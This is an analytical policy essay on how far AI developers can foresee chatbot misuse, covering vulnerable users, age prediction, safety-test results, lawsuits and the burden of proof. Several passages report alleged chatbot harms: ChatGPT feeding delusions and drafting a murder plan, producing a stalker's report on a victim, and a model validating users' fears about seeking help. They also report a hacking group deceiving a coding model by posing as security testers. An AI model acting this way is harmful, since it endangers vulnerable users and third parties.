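Temporary conditions fit this article less well. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission accepted that temporary unemployment or debt can count as a specific social or economic situation, but it excluded loneliness, reasoning that anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a).

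Under Article 9(9), providers of high-risk systems must consider whether, "in view of its intended purpose", the system is likely to have an adverse impact on under-18s and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. A company that sells a chatbot for ranking applicants would have to consider 16-year-olds applying for apprenticeships, but not obviously a 15-year-old who confides in the chatbot at night, since that is not part of its intended purpose.

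The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, fits the teenager's case better. It requires consumer products to be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The assessment must cover the categories of consumers who use the product, in particular vulnerable ones such as children, older people and persons with disabilities. A company cannot avoid this by stating that the product is for adults. However, the regulation defines a product as an "item", and lawyers disagree about whether software alone is one, although a talking toy with a chatbot inside clearly is.

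### Minimum ages, age prediction and parental controls

Anthropic bans under-18s from its own chatbot, while OpenAI allows teenagers aged 13 and over and adjusts the model's behavior for them. These approaches lead to different kinds of tests.

Anthropic requires users to confirm that they are at least 18 when they sign up. Its *Protecting well-being of users* explains that software flags people who say in conversation that they are younger, and that the company closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. A business that builds a product for children on Anthropic's models must add its own safeguards. The age limit avoids exposing teenagers to a product made for adults, but a 15-year-old who knows about it has a reason to hide their age, and one who mentions their age while asking for help may lose the account.

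Other companies restrict teenagers' access. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors. Kentucky later sued the company, alleging that its age gates and filters were ineffective or easy to bypass. According to Bloomberg Government, the complaint describes a minor who mentioned suicidal intent more than 50 times without the service alerting her parents or directing her to help.

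OpenAI set out its plan for age prediction in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) and began using the system in January 2026. The software estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as their stated age, the age of their account, when they are active and how they use the chatbot. If the estimate is uncertain, users get the version for teenagers. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age, for example with a selfie. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.

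OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, has included principles for users aged 13 to 17 since December 2025. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to follow such rules when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". The model should not engage in romantic roleplay, encourage age-restricted challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person.

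"Known or predicted" covers more teenagers than California's "knows" because it includes users the software judges to be minors. The 15-year-old who gave a false birth year would get these protections unless the software mistook them for an adult, in which case the ordinary rules would apply, including any provisions for people in crisis.

### What the tests measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of single messages and of whole conversations. For the conversations, the company's policy experts write a description of a user, including their aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. Neither Anthropic's description of this method nor OpenAI's description of its under-18 tests gives the number of turns. The figures for GPT-5 come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the August and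 October 2025 versions.

| Test | Who the user is | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, suicide and self-harm | Author of a written prompt that may signal risk | One message | 99.3% harmless without a system prompt; 100% on claude.ai |
| Anthropic, suicide and self-harm | A person described by policy experts and played by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several turns | 60% appropriate without a system prompt; 94% on claude.ai |
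| Anthropic, disordered eating | Author of a written prompt that may signal risk | One message | 95.7% harmless without a system prompt; 99.4% on claude.ai |
| OpenAI, six under-18 categories | A teenager in a hard case derived from real use, with teen protections on | No number of turns given | GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six |
| OpenAI, emotional reliance | A user in a hard case modelled on real use | Conversation | 50.7% acceptable in August; 97.6% in October |
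| OpenAI, mental health, including delusion and mania | A user in a hard case modelled on real use | Conversation | 27.3% acceptable in August; 92.6% in October |

Anthropic's model handled almost all individual messages safely but did much worse over whole conversations. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts before every chat, raised the score from 60 to 94 per cent. The prompt affected the score more than the choice of model did. Without it, other recent Claude models scored between 54 and 69 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. Anthropic's experts found that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help, even while discouraging self-harm. The company revised the system prompt before launch, which partly fixed the problem.

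That prompt protects users of claude.ai, which 15-year-olds aren't allowed to use. Teenagers are more likely to have legitimate access to the model through another company's app, which doesn't automatically include Anthropic's prompt. Anthropic encourages app developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress. The 60 per cent figure shows how much depends on whether developers follow this advice, although it doesn't measure any particular app.

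Anthropic also reports results for "child safety", but the tests it describes mostly concern people who might exploit children. They include requests for sexual material about minors, attempts to normalise child marriage and questions about grooming. The score of 100 per cent in conversations on claude.ai therefore provides little evidence of how the model would treat a child user.

OpenAI tests for child users in six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. But it runs these tests with the protections for under-18s already in place, so they don't cover cases where age prediction fails, such as when the software takes a 15-year-old for an adult.

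For users who are temporarily vulnerable, OpenAI uses conversations in which the danger is apparent only from the whole exchange. It also tests a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This suits a crisis that develops over a week, but it requires keeping some record of when a user was most vulnerable.

Scores like these also depend heavily on how the answers are graded. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, the company uses language models to grade the GPT-5 tests against its own policies. Under this grading, the failure rate on the mental health test fell from about 73 to 7 per cent, a cut of roughly nine-tenths. Human experts who compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on challenging mental health conversations found only 39 per cent fewer undesired answers. The two comparisons used different older models, so the figures don't contradict each other,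 but the experts' result is a useful check on the automated one. Updated graders also explain a rise from 64 to 94 per cent on self-harm conversations, according to *Section 8*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Progress between releases has been uneven. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it reported regressions in how they handled suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives child-safety and mental-health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

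An outside review was much harsher than the companies' own tests. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* rated chatbots' risk for teenagers seeking mental health support as "Unacceptable". The American children's charity tested leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and found that they had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide but could not safely handle the full range of conditions, from ongoing anxiety to acute crises. Those models are now a year old, but conversations without explicit mentions of suicide are still among the hardest to test.

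### The same answer for a different person

A model can give an answer that is safe for most people but dangerous for the person who asked. For example, a strict diet plan may suit a healthy adult but harm a 15-year-old recovering from an eating disorder. Graders who see only the question and the answer will pass the plan because they don't know who asked for it.

Kempermann and colleagues measured this effect in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025). They collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and wrote profiles of users with different degrees of vulnerability. Evaluators scored the same answers, some knowing the user's circumstances and others not. For highly vulnerable users, the average score was 5 out of 7 (safe) without this information and 3 out of 7 (somewhat unsafe) with it.

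The researchers also rewrote the questions to include the details that people said they would disclose about their situation, but the answers were not significantly safer. The study was exploratory and covered two subjects, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a conversation about self-harm.

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), Wu and colleagues built 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, each with and without the user's background, and tested six models. Giving the models this background raised their safety scores by 43.2 per cent. The researchers also built a system that chooses what to ask the user before answering. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised scores by up to 31.6 per cent.

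The difference probably arises because Wu and colleagues supplied background that people don't volunteer. The 15-year-old may write only "how do I stop feeling like this", without mentioning their age, their history or that they are alone in the house. A developer can train the model to ask for this background and test whether it does. The developer can also tell the grader who the simulated user is, which takes little effort and doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy.

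### Privacy, refusals and adults' freedom

Outside a test, developers have to collect information to learn about a user. Age prediction involves analysing the behaviour of every user, including adults, and an adult misclassified as a minor may have to provide a photograph or an identity document. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in 2025 that this compromises adults' privacy but considered it a worthy trade-off.

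Software that estimates age can misclassify both teenagers and adults. Suppose 100,000 of a product's million users are under 18, and the software recognises 90 per cent of the teenagers but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for teenagers. It would treat 10,000 teenagers as adults and 45,000 adults as teenagers. A more cautious setting might recognise 97 per cent of the teenagers but misjudge 15 per cent of the adults. Only 3,000 teenagers would then be treated as adults, but 135,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept a restricted product.

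Alerts raise a different privacy problem. In 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It later planned to contact parents in cases involving teenagers, and the authorities if it could not reach the parents in an emergency. An alert might save the 15-year-old's life, but it might also reveal their secrets to a violent parent, and a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in anyone. The case for an alert is strong when death seems imminent and much weaker for ordinary unhappiness.

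Excessive refusal seems to be a smaller problem, at least in these tests. With Anthropic's system prompt, the model refused 0.45 per cent of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, and without it, none. The improvement in risky conversations outweighs that small increase. However, the measure only counts refusals of single messages. A bereaved adult who gets a helpline number in every reply may find the chatbot useless even if it never refuses to answer.

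Adults have reasons to want things that a company would sensibly deny a teenager. Altman's example was a novelist who needs help with a scene about suicide. A developer could avoid checking ages by applying the same rules to everyone, but rules written for teenagers would deny the novelist that help, and rules written for adults would let a 15-year-old get the scene too.

Some protections are appropriate for both teenagers and adults, so a developer can provide them without knowing anyone's age. These include noticing a crisis, withholding instructions for self-harm and encouraging contact with another person. A developer needs to estimate age only for features that adults may reasonably have and teenagers should not, such as romantic roleplay. Limiting age checks to those features would spare most adults an age check, and a distressed 15-year-old would still get help even if the software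 estimated their age as 30.

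## What counts as evidence that a use was foreseeable

If a developer fails to plan for a 15-year-old in distress, a recruiter with eighty CVs or a graduate who wants to make a weapon, and one of them causes or suffers harm, a court or regulator will look for evidence that the developer should have expected it. Lawyers call knowledge of a danger "notice". A company has actual notice of a danger it knows about, and an e-mail that warns its safety team about a particular user can be enough. It has constructive notice of a danger it ought to know about. A well-known study that nobody at the company has read gives it constructive notice at most.

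There are roughly six kinds of evidence, from least to most direct: published research and expert warnings, incidents with similar products, the developer's own tests, threat intelligence reports (accounts of misuse that security teams have detected), statistics on how people use the product, and reports about a named user. Direct evidence isn't always reliable, so a careful study can be stronger evidence than an angry e-mail about a user.

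### An official inventory

The EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing to an official list of where to look for this evidence. Measure 3.1 covers what a developer can learn without examining its own model, and Samwald and colleagues suggest eight methods for this. Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release and lists eleven methods. Most of these methods correspond to one of the six kinds of evidence.

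| Evidence | Methods in the Code | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Research and expert warnings | 3.1: literature reviews, expert panels, surveys of ordinary people, including vulnerable groups | Informed people expected the harm |
| Incidents with similar products | 3.1: incident databases, market analyses | The harm has happened elsewhere |
| The developer's own tests | 3.2: model evaluations, including open-ended testing | The model can contribute to the harm |
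| Threat intelligence | 3.5: monitoring of public forums, known malware and software repositories | Some people already misuse models this way |
| Aggregate usage data | 3.5: privacy-preserving logging, records of broken use restrictions | Roughly how many users do it |
| A report about a named user | 3.5: user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms | A particular person may do it |

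Both lists consist of examples, so a developer can leave a method out. The Code is also voluntary, and the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter doesn't require them to find out how recruiters rank applicants. Still, a large developer that has signed the Code will struggle to argue that it didn't know where to look for evidence of foreseeable uses.

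One method in Measure 3.5 is to collect information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. A developer that uses this method has to expect that some people will do what it forbids, and it should check how often they do.

### Warnings and earlier incidents

Published research can show that a careful company would have known about a danger. Psychologists described people's tendency to over-rely on machines long before recruiters used chatbots to rank job applicants, so any developer could have foreseen that some recruiters would accept a ranking without reading the applications.

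Researchers have predicted nearly every harm that AI could cause, so a lawyer who searches the literature after an accident will find the paper that predicted it and ignore the hundreds of predictions that did not come true. A warning is stronger evidence that a use was foreseeable if several independent groups have made it, or if it describes who would misuse the system and how. A phrase like "possible misuse by malicious actors" is too vague to be of much use to a developer.

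A lack of research doesn't excuse a developer, at least under the Code. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists can't yet assess fully, and want developers to extrapolate from current adoption rates. A company with 10 million users that expects 100 million next year should therefore consider what 100 million people might do.

Incidents are more direct evidence because somebody has already suffered the harm. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* lists three lawsuits against OpenAI from the second half of 2025. Two concern the suicides of a 16-year-old and a 23-year-old, and the third a man who killed his mother and then himself. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes later cases brought by bereaved families before a San Francisco court. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*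 reports another later suit, alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and drew up a plan for her to murder him.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be evidence that a company was on notice that people in crisis confide in its chatbot. The suit does not establish fault, because it is only an allegation and a court may find that the chatbot played no part in what happened. The number of suits is a poor guide to how common a harm is, because it also depends on how many people use the product and how much publicity earlier cases received.

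Some harms also go unreported. An applicant who never gets an interview usually doesn't know that a recruiter used a chatbot to rank candidates, so an incident database could contain almost no unfair rankings even if thousands took place. It would probably include a teenager's death linked to a chatbot, because the parents might find the conversations on a phone.

### What a test can and cannot show

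A developer's own tests provide more specific evidence than incidents involving other developers' models, because they are run on the model it is about to release. These tests can show that the model gives a dangerous answer when asked for one, but neither they nor uplift studies can show that anyone will ask.

Test scores can show that a developer knew its model could fail, but they may give little idea of how often it did. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because models were likely to get them wrong, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A plaintiff therefore couldn't infer from the score that the model failed in 9 per cent of all such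 conversations.

A clean result can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose testers run 3,000 varied conversations and see no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because about 5 per cent of such tests would find nothing at that rate. If users have a million similar conversations a week, that rate would produce about a thousand dangerous answers each week.

Plaintiffs can also use a safeguard as evidence. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint in a stalking case, the law firm Edelson PC points out that OpenAI has an internal category called "Mass Casualty Weapons" for flagging accounts, and argues that this "strongly suggests" the problem is widespread. The category does show that OpenAI foresaw such misuse, but not that the misuse is common, because a developer may also build safeguards against rare misuse.

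### Threat intelligence and usage studies

Threat intelligence shows which misuses people have already tried. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool in attacks on about thirty organisations. The attackers had told the model they were doing legitimate security work. Since that report, companies with similar tools have had good reason to test how those tools respond when a hacker claims to be a security tester.

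Published misuse reports describe only attackers who were caught. A developer that bases its threat actors on these reports will tend to plan for careless attackers and overlook those who leave fewer traces. A graduate who asks twelve unremarkable questions from three accounts, for example, might never appear in a report. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have commercial reasons to describe misuse they stopped.

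A developer that has published its model's weights can't see most of the misuse. It has to rely on outside traces such as forum posts, software repositories and malware, all of which are in Measure 3.5.

Usage studies also cover ordinary users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and academic colleagues, used software to sort a large sample of messages by topic without anyone reading them. It classed about 2 per cent under relationships and personal reflection. The study is good evidence of how most adults use ChatGPT, but it reveals little about teenagers or people who want weapons, because the sample excluded users who had given an age under 18 and accounts that OpenAI had banned.

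In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI notes that some people fall into more than one group.

### The arithmetic of scale

Even small percentages of ChatGPT's users amount to many people. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", which is true of their share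 but doesn't reflect how many people are involved.

Much rarer behaviour also becomes predictable at this scale. If each of N users independently has a small probability p of doing something in a year, the expected number who do it is N × p. The probability that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

Suppose one user in ten million will try to misuse a chatbot in a particular way during the year.

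| Users | Expected number of cases | Probability of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The small company could reasonably treat this misuse as a remote possibility, but the large one should expect about ten cases a year. A misuse can therefore be foreseeable for one developer but not another, even if both offer the same model.

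With 800 million users, almost any behaviour is nearly certain to occur, including behaviour that no company could sensibly prevent, so a court that relied on this arithmetic alone would find almost everything foreseeable. A firm that sells ten million kitchen knives can be sure that somebody will stab a person with one, but that doesn't make the firm responsible for the stabbing. The severity of the harm and the burden of precautions still matter, as they do in Learned Hand's formula. The result also depends on p, which is usually a guess for rare and terrible acts.

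Even OpenAI's measured shares are uncertain because, as the company acknowledges, false flags inflate the count of anything rare. If 0.02 per cent of users truly had signs of psychosis or mania and the software wrongly flagged another 0.05 per cent, OpenAI would measure 0.07 per cent and count 560,000 people instead of 160,000. Experts also disagree about these cases, and clinicians who judged the model's answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

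A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the annual total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to design for a small group with lasting problems or a large group in short-term distress.

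Spot checks can easily miss a rare problem. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 per cent of messages. At that rate, a company that read 1,000 messages at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no such signs, and might honestly believe its users were fine.

OpenAI's percentages are more than a year old, and the company warned that they could change materially as its methods and users changed. If they still held for a billion weekly users, the totals would be 1.5 million and 700,000. These figures cover people in distress, whether or not the chatbot harmed them, and many would have been in distress without it. But OpenAI has had actual notice since October 2025, at the latest, that very large numbers of users in crisis turn to ChatGPT.

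### Foreseeing a harm and foreseeing a person

None of these totals identifies the person who will come to harm or hurt someone else. Two lawsuits against OpenAI show why this matters.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A former student awaits trial and has pleaded not guilty. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that one victim's widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that the accused asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. State authorities say that ChatGPT also gave information about guns and ammunition. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available online. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor has filed a separate suit.

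The widow said in a statement that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both statements could be true, because the widow is talking about a kind of harm and OpenAI about one man's intentions.

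What the company needed to foresee depends on what it should have done. If it should have called the police about this user, it needed some reason to suspect him in particular. Expecting that some users would plan attacks would be enough if the company should have designed the chatbot differently for everyone. The widow's suit combines the two, because she argues that OpenAI should have built a system that alerts someone when a conversation reveals a specific plan for imminent harm. Such a system would have to be designed for attackers in general but work on individual conversations. A question about busy hours would not be enough to trigger it, since students planning a meal ask the same thing, but a series of questions about crowds, guns and ammunition might be.

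The three suits that Ayanian lists began after the shooting, so they can't show what OpenAI should have expected in April 2025. The widow would need to point to earlier incidents or internal documents.

In the stalking case, a woman suing as Jane Doe says she warned OpenAI about a specific user, her former boyfriend. Edelson PC alleges the following on her behalf. On 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal. The next day it apologised and restored his access. He then sent its safety team a series of agitated e-mails, one of which linked to a ChatGPT-generated "behavioral score report" on Doe under her full name. On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. In January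 2026, police arrested the man, who faced charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the e-mails quoted in the complaint, unless OpenAI meant something narrower by "the situation", such as the man's imminent release from custody. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the complaint and had identified and suspended the relevant accounts. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked for several weeks and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. The emergency order did not decide what OpenAI should have foreseen.

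If Doe's account is accurate, her e-mail gave OpenAI actual notice that this man was using its product to harass her. The earlier flag is weaker evidence of such notice because it concerned weapons. Edelson PC calls the later bomb threats "squarely consistent" with the flag, but they match only if one describes both as violence in general. As in the oven door example, a broader description makes the harm easier to foresee.

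*Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives two main reasons to doubt most of Doe's claims: she alleges emotional distress without physical injury, and the US Constitution limits liability for speech. Neither reason depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, so Doe could lose even if she proved that it was.

After a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI. The province alleges that OpenAI staff had flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a US court to dismiss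 the victims' and families' suits. If the province's allegation is true, OpenAI had a warning about a particular user from its own staff.

A report about a named user is the most direct evidence available, but it can be false. A stalker could accuse his victim of stalking to get her account closed. Honest complainants also see only part of what happened. Doe, for example, had no access to the chat logs and reconstructed the events from e-mails and documents the man had sent her. A company should investigate such a report promptly, but it can't simply ban every user someone accuses.

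### Hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious beforehand. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, by asking participants about a city's decision whether to take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those deciding beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost, but a majority of those who learned that the flood had happened judged it negligent not to take precautions.

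Edelson PC relies on hindsight when it argues that the man's arrest "confirmed" that OpenAI had been right to close his account. The arrest came more than four months after the company restored his access, so it can't show what the reviewer should have concluded in August. The complaint also says that the account under review contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", but the evidence it describes for those titles is a screenshot from about 25 September, nearly four weeks after the review. The logs should show whether the conversations were already there in August.

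The best protection against hindsight is to use dated records and include the cases where no harm followed. Suppose OpenAI's software flagged 1,000 accounts for the same reason in one month, a reviewer restored one of them within a day, and the police later arrested its owner. The flag would look damning in court, but the reviewer would have seen it as one of a thousand. If only three accounts had been flagged, restoring one that quickly would be much harder to defend.

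A developer may also claim that nobody could have predicted a harm that its own staff had predicted in writing. Dated records guard against this too, if the developer kept them.

### Does testing make a company more liable?

Some lawyers and engineers worry that a company is safer if it doesn't look for trouble. The argument has five steps:

1. A company that tests for a misuse, and finds it, creates a record of the danger.
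2. Plaintiffs can obtain the record and use it to prove that the company knew.
3. A company that knew of a danger is likely to pay more than one that didn't.
4. A company that never tested has no such record, so it will pay less for the same harm.
5. Companies try to reduce what they pay, so they will test less.

The first two steps are sound. Plaintiffs already treat a flagging category as an admission, and In Compliance Magazine warns manufacturers that a hazard listed in a risk assessment can be used the same way. The third step is usually right too, because courts may make a company that consciously disregarded a danger pay punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and which Doe is seeking.

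The "should have known" standard applies at the fourth step. If a careful company would have run the test, a court can treat one that didn't as though it had seen the result, so a company can't escape liability just by having no record of the risk. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Doe's claim that OpenAI wrongly gave access to users it "knew or should have known" were likely to be dangerous.

Testing can save or lose a company money, depending on how far the company can reduce the risk it finds. Suppose an untested model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a harm, and the company would pay $10 million if it had no record of the danger or $25 million if it had one. Without a test, it expects to pay $2 million. If testing leads to a fix that cuts the chance to 5 per cent, it expects to pay $1.25 million, so testing saves money before counting the cost of the test. But if the best available fix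 cuts the chance only to 12 per cent, the company expects to pay $3 million, which is $1 million more than if it had not tested.

If courts hold that the company should have known, and make it pay $20 million even without a record, ignorance costs $4 million. The company should then test even if it has only the weaker fix. The disincentive to test is therefore greatest for problems that a developer can find but not solve, which are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about.

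The standard leaves several problems unsolved. Courts judge what a company should have known partly by what others in its industry know, so if no developer tests for something, each can argue that the others didn't know about it either. The problem is worse for new abilities, because only the developer can examine a model before its release. If nobody ran a test, a plaintiff may also struggle to show what it would have found, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Some rules still require actual knowledge, including the duties towards minors in California's companion chatbot law.

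A developer can also test without writing much down, or send every worrying result through its lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential. Its engineers would then know about the danger, but the colleagues who need to fix it might not.

The Code of Practice partly addresses this because it commits signatories to open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour that nobody expected. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models unless an exemption applies. The evaluators can publish what they find, so the developer doesn't control the whole record. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That should reassure a developer dealing with the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't prevent an American plaintiff from using the report.

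### The privacy cost of better evidence

A developer can get better evidence by watching its users more closely. Aggregate statistics require relatively little intrusion, since software can sort conversations and give analysts only the totals. Measure 3.5 suggests privacy-preserving logging for this reason. But the developer can't learn from totals that one man is writing reports about his former girlfriend; it has to look at his account.

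Having staff check every user who shows signs of trouble would be a huge intrusion. They would read some of the most private things anyone types into a computer, and many of those users would be in no immediate danger. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time.

The company must also decide how long to keep conversations. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about a serious incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of it, and they want developers to document relevant information in advance. Keeping complete logs for longer makes it easier for a company to establish what it knew about a dangerous user, but it also increases what a hacker, a hostile government or a prying employee can learn about everyone else.

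A sensible compromise is to use totals to decide which kinds of harm to plan for, and to read individual conversations only after a specific warning, such as a serious flag or a credible complaint. Doe's e-mail, if it reached OpenAI as she says, would have justified reviewing one account without any new surveillance. The Florida case is harder to handle this way because no outsider is known to have warned OpenAI about the accused. The company would have needed software to examine students' conversations, including those of students who were only asking when lunch was busy, to notice him.

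## Who has to prove foreseeability

Developers hold most of the evidence about how people use their products, including chat logs, test results and internal warnings. Outsiders may never see it unless a rule makes the developer produce it. The burden of proof is therefore important, because it determines who has to supply evidence on a point and who loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced.

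The burden of proving foreseeability can refer to three different things. A developer may have to look for likely misuses before it releases a model. It may have to justify its assumptions about users, usually to a regulator. And if someone is harmed and the case goes to court, one side has to prove that the use was or was not foreseeable.

Suppose a chatbot's terms set a minimum age of 18, so the company assumes that no minors use it. If the company has the burden of looking, it must check whether minors use the chatbot anyway. If it has the burden of justifying, it must explain to a regulator why it thinks the age limit works. If a 15-year-old is then harmed, the parents may have to prove that the company should have expected minors to use the chatbot, or the company may have to prove that it had no reason to expect them.

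Which side has the burden of proof can decide a dispute even when everyone agrees on the data. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the plausible effect of AI help on novices ranged from slightly reducing their chance of success to more than doubling it. Given that range, a critic couldn't prove that the models helped, and a developer couldn't prove that they didn't double the chance of success, so whichever side had to prove its claim would fail.

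### Before release in the EU

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse (Article 9) and demonstrate that the system complies whenever a national authority makes a reasoned request (Article 16). It must also keep its technical documentation for ten years. But providers of recruitment tools check their own compliance, and no authority approves the tools before they go on sale. Unless an authority asks, it may never learn how a provider decided which misuses were foreseeable.

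A provider has less to justify if its system is outside the high-risk category. If the system has a purpose listed in Annex III but qualifies for an exemption, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, the provider must document why the exemption applies. But a company whose documents consistently exclude recruitment can argue that its chatbot has no listed purpose, so it apparently doesn't have to record anything. The authority would then have to find a contradiction, such as a web page aimed at HR teams.

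The Act does the opposite for the largest general-purpose models, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities. A provider that thinks such a model poses no systemic risk has to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to the European Commission. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the systemic-risk duties apply.

### When an employer becomes the provider

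Article 25 can transfer these burdens to another company. A deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a developer's documents consistently rule out using its chatbot to rank job applicants. An employer connects the chatbot to its recruitment inbox anyway, writes a standing instruction to score every CV, and tells its recruiters to interview the ten highest scorers. If this changes the intended purpose, the employer takes on a provider's duties and the original developer stops being the provider of that system. The employer then has to look for foreseeable misuse, write the technical documentation and be ready to justify its assessment to an authority.

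The employer would struggle to do this assessment well, because it didn't train the model and can't easily examine it. The original provider normally has to help with information and technical access, but an employer that ignores a clear ban takes on the duties without any right to the provider's test results. That may be fair to the provider, but it makes a thorough assessment unlikely.

It is also unclear what a deployer has to do to change an intended purpose, since the Act defines the purpose by what the provider intends. On a literal reading, no deployer could ever change it. Legislators presumably meant this to be possible, since they included deployers, and setting up a permanent scoring system seems a clear enough example. When a recruiter pastes in eighty CVs one afternoon, that looks more like misuse. If that is right, nobody has a provider's duties towards those eighty applicants,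 because the developer has excluded the use and the employer hasn't changed the purpose.

### Frameworks that developers write themselves

Under California's SB 53, no state body approves the frameworks that large developers publish, so they don't have to persuade anyone that their assumptions are right. If the Attorney General thinks a developer has broken its framework or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General has to sue and prove it. The law also excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

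A developer could therefore assume that only novices will try to misuse its model for weapons, publish that assumption and follow it. If the assumption proved wrong, the state would have trouble showing a violation.

Some voluntary frameworks ask for more: a "strong argument" that a model is safe enough, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. To argue that a chatbot doesn't help science graduates make a weapon, for example, the developer would need something like a study in which graduates with the chatbot did no better than graduates without it, and which was large enough to detect a worrying difference. Reporting that testers found no evidence of such help isn't enough, since a small or careless study would also find none.

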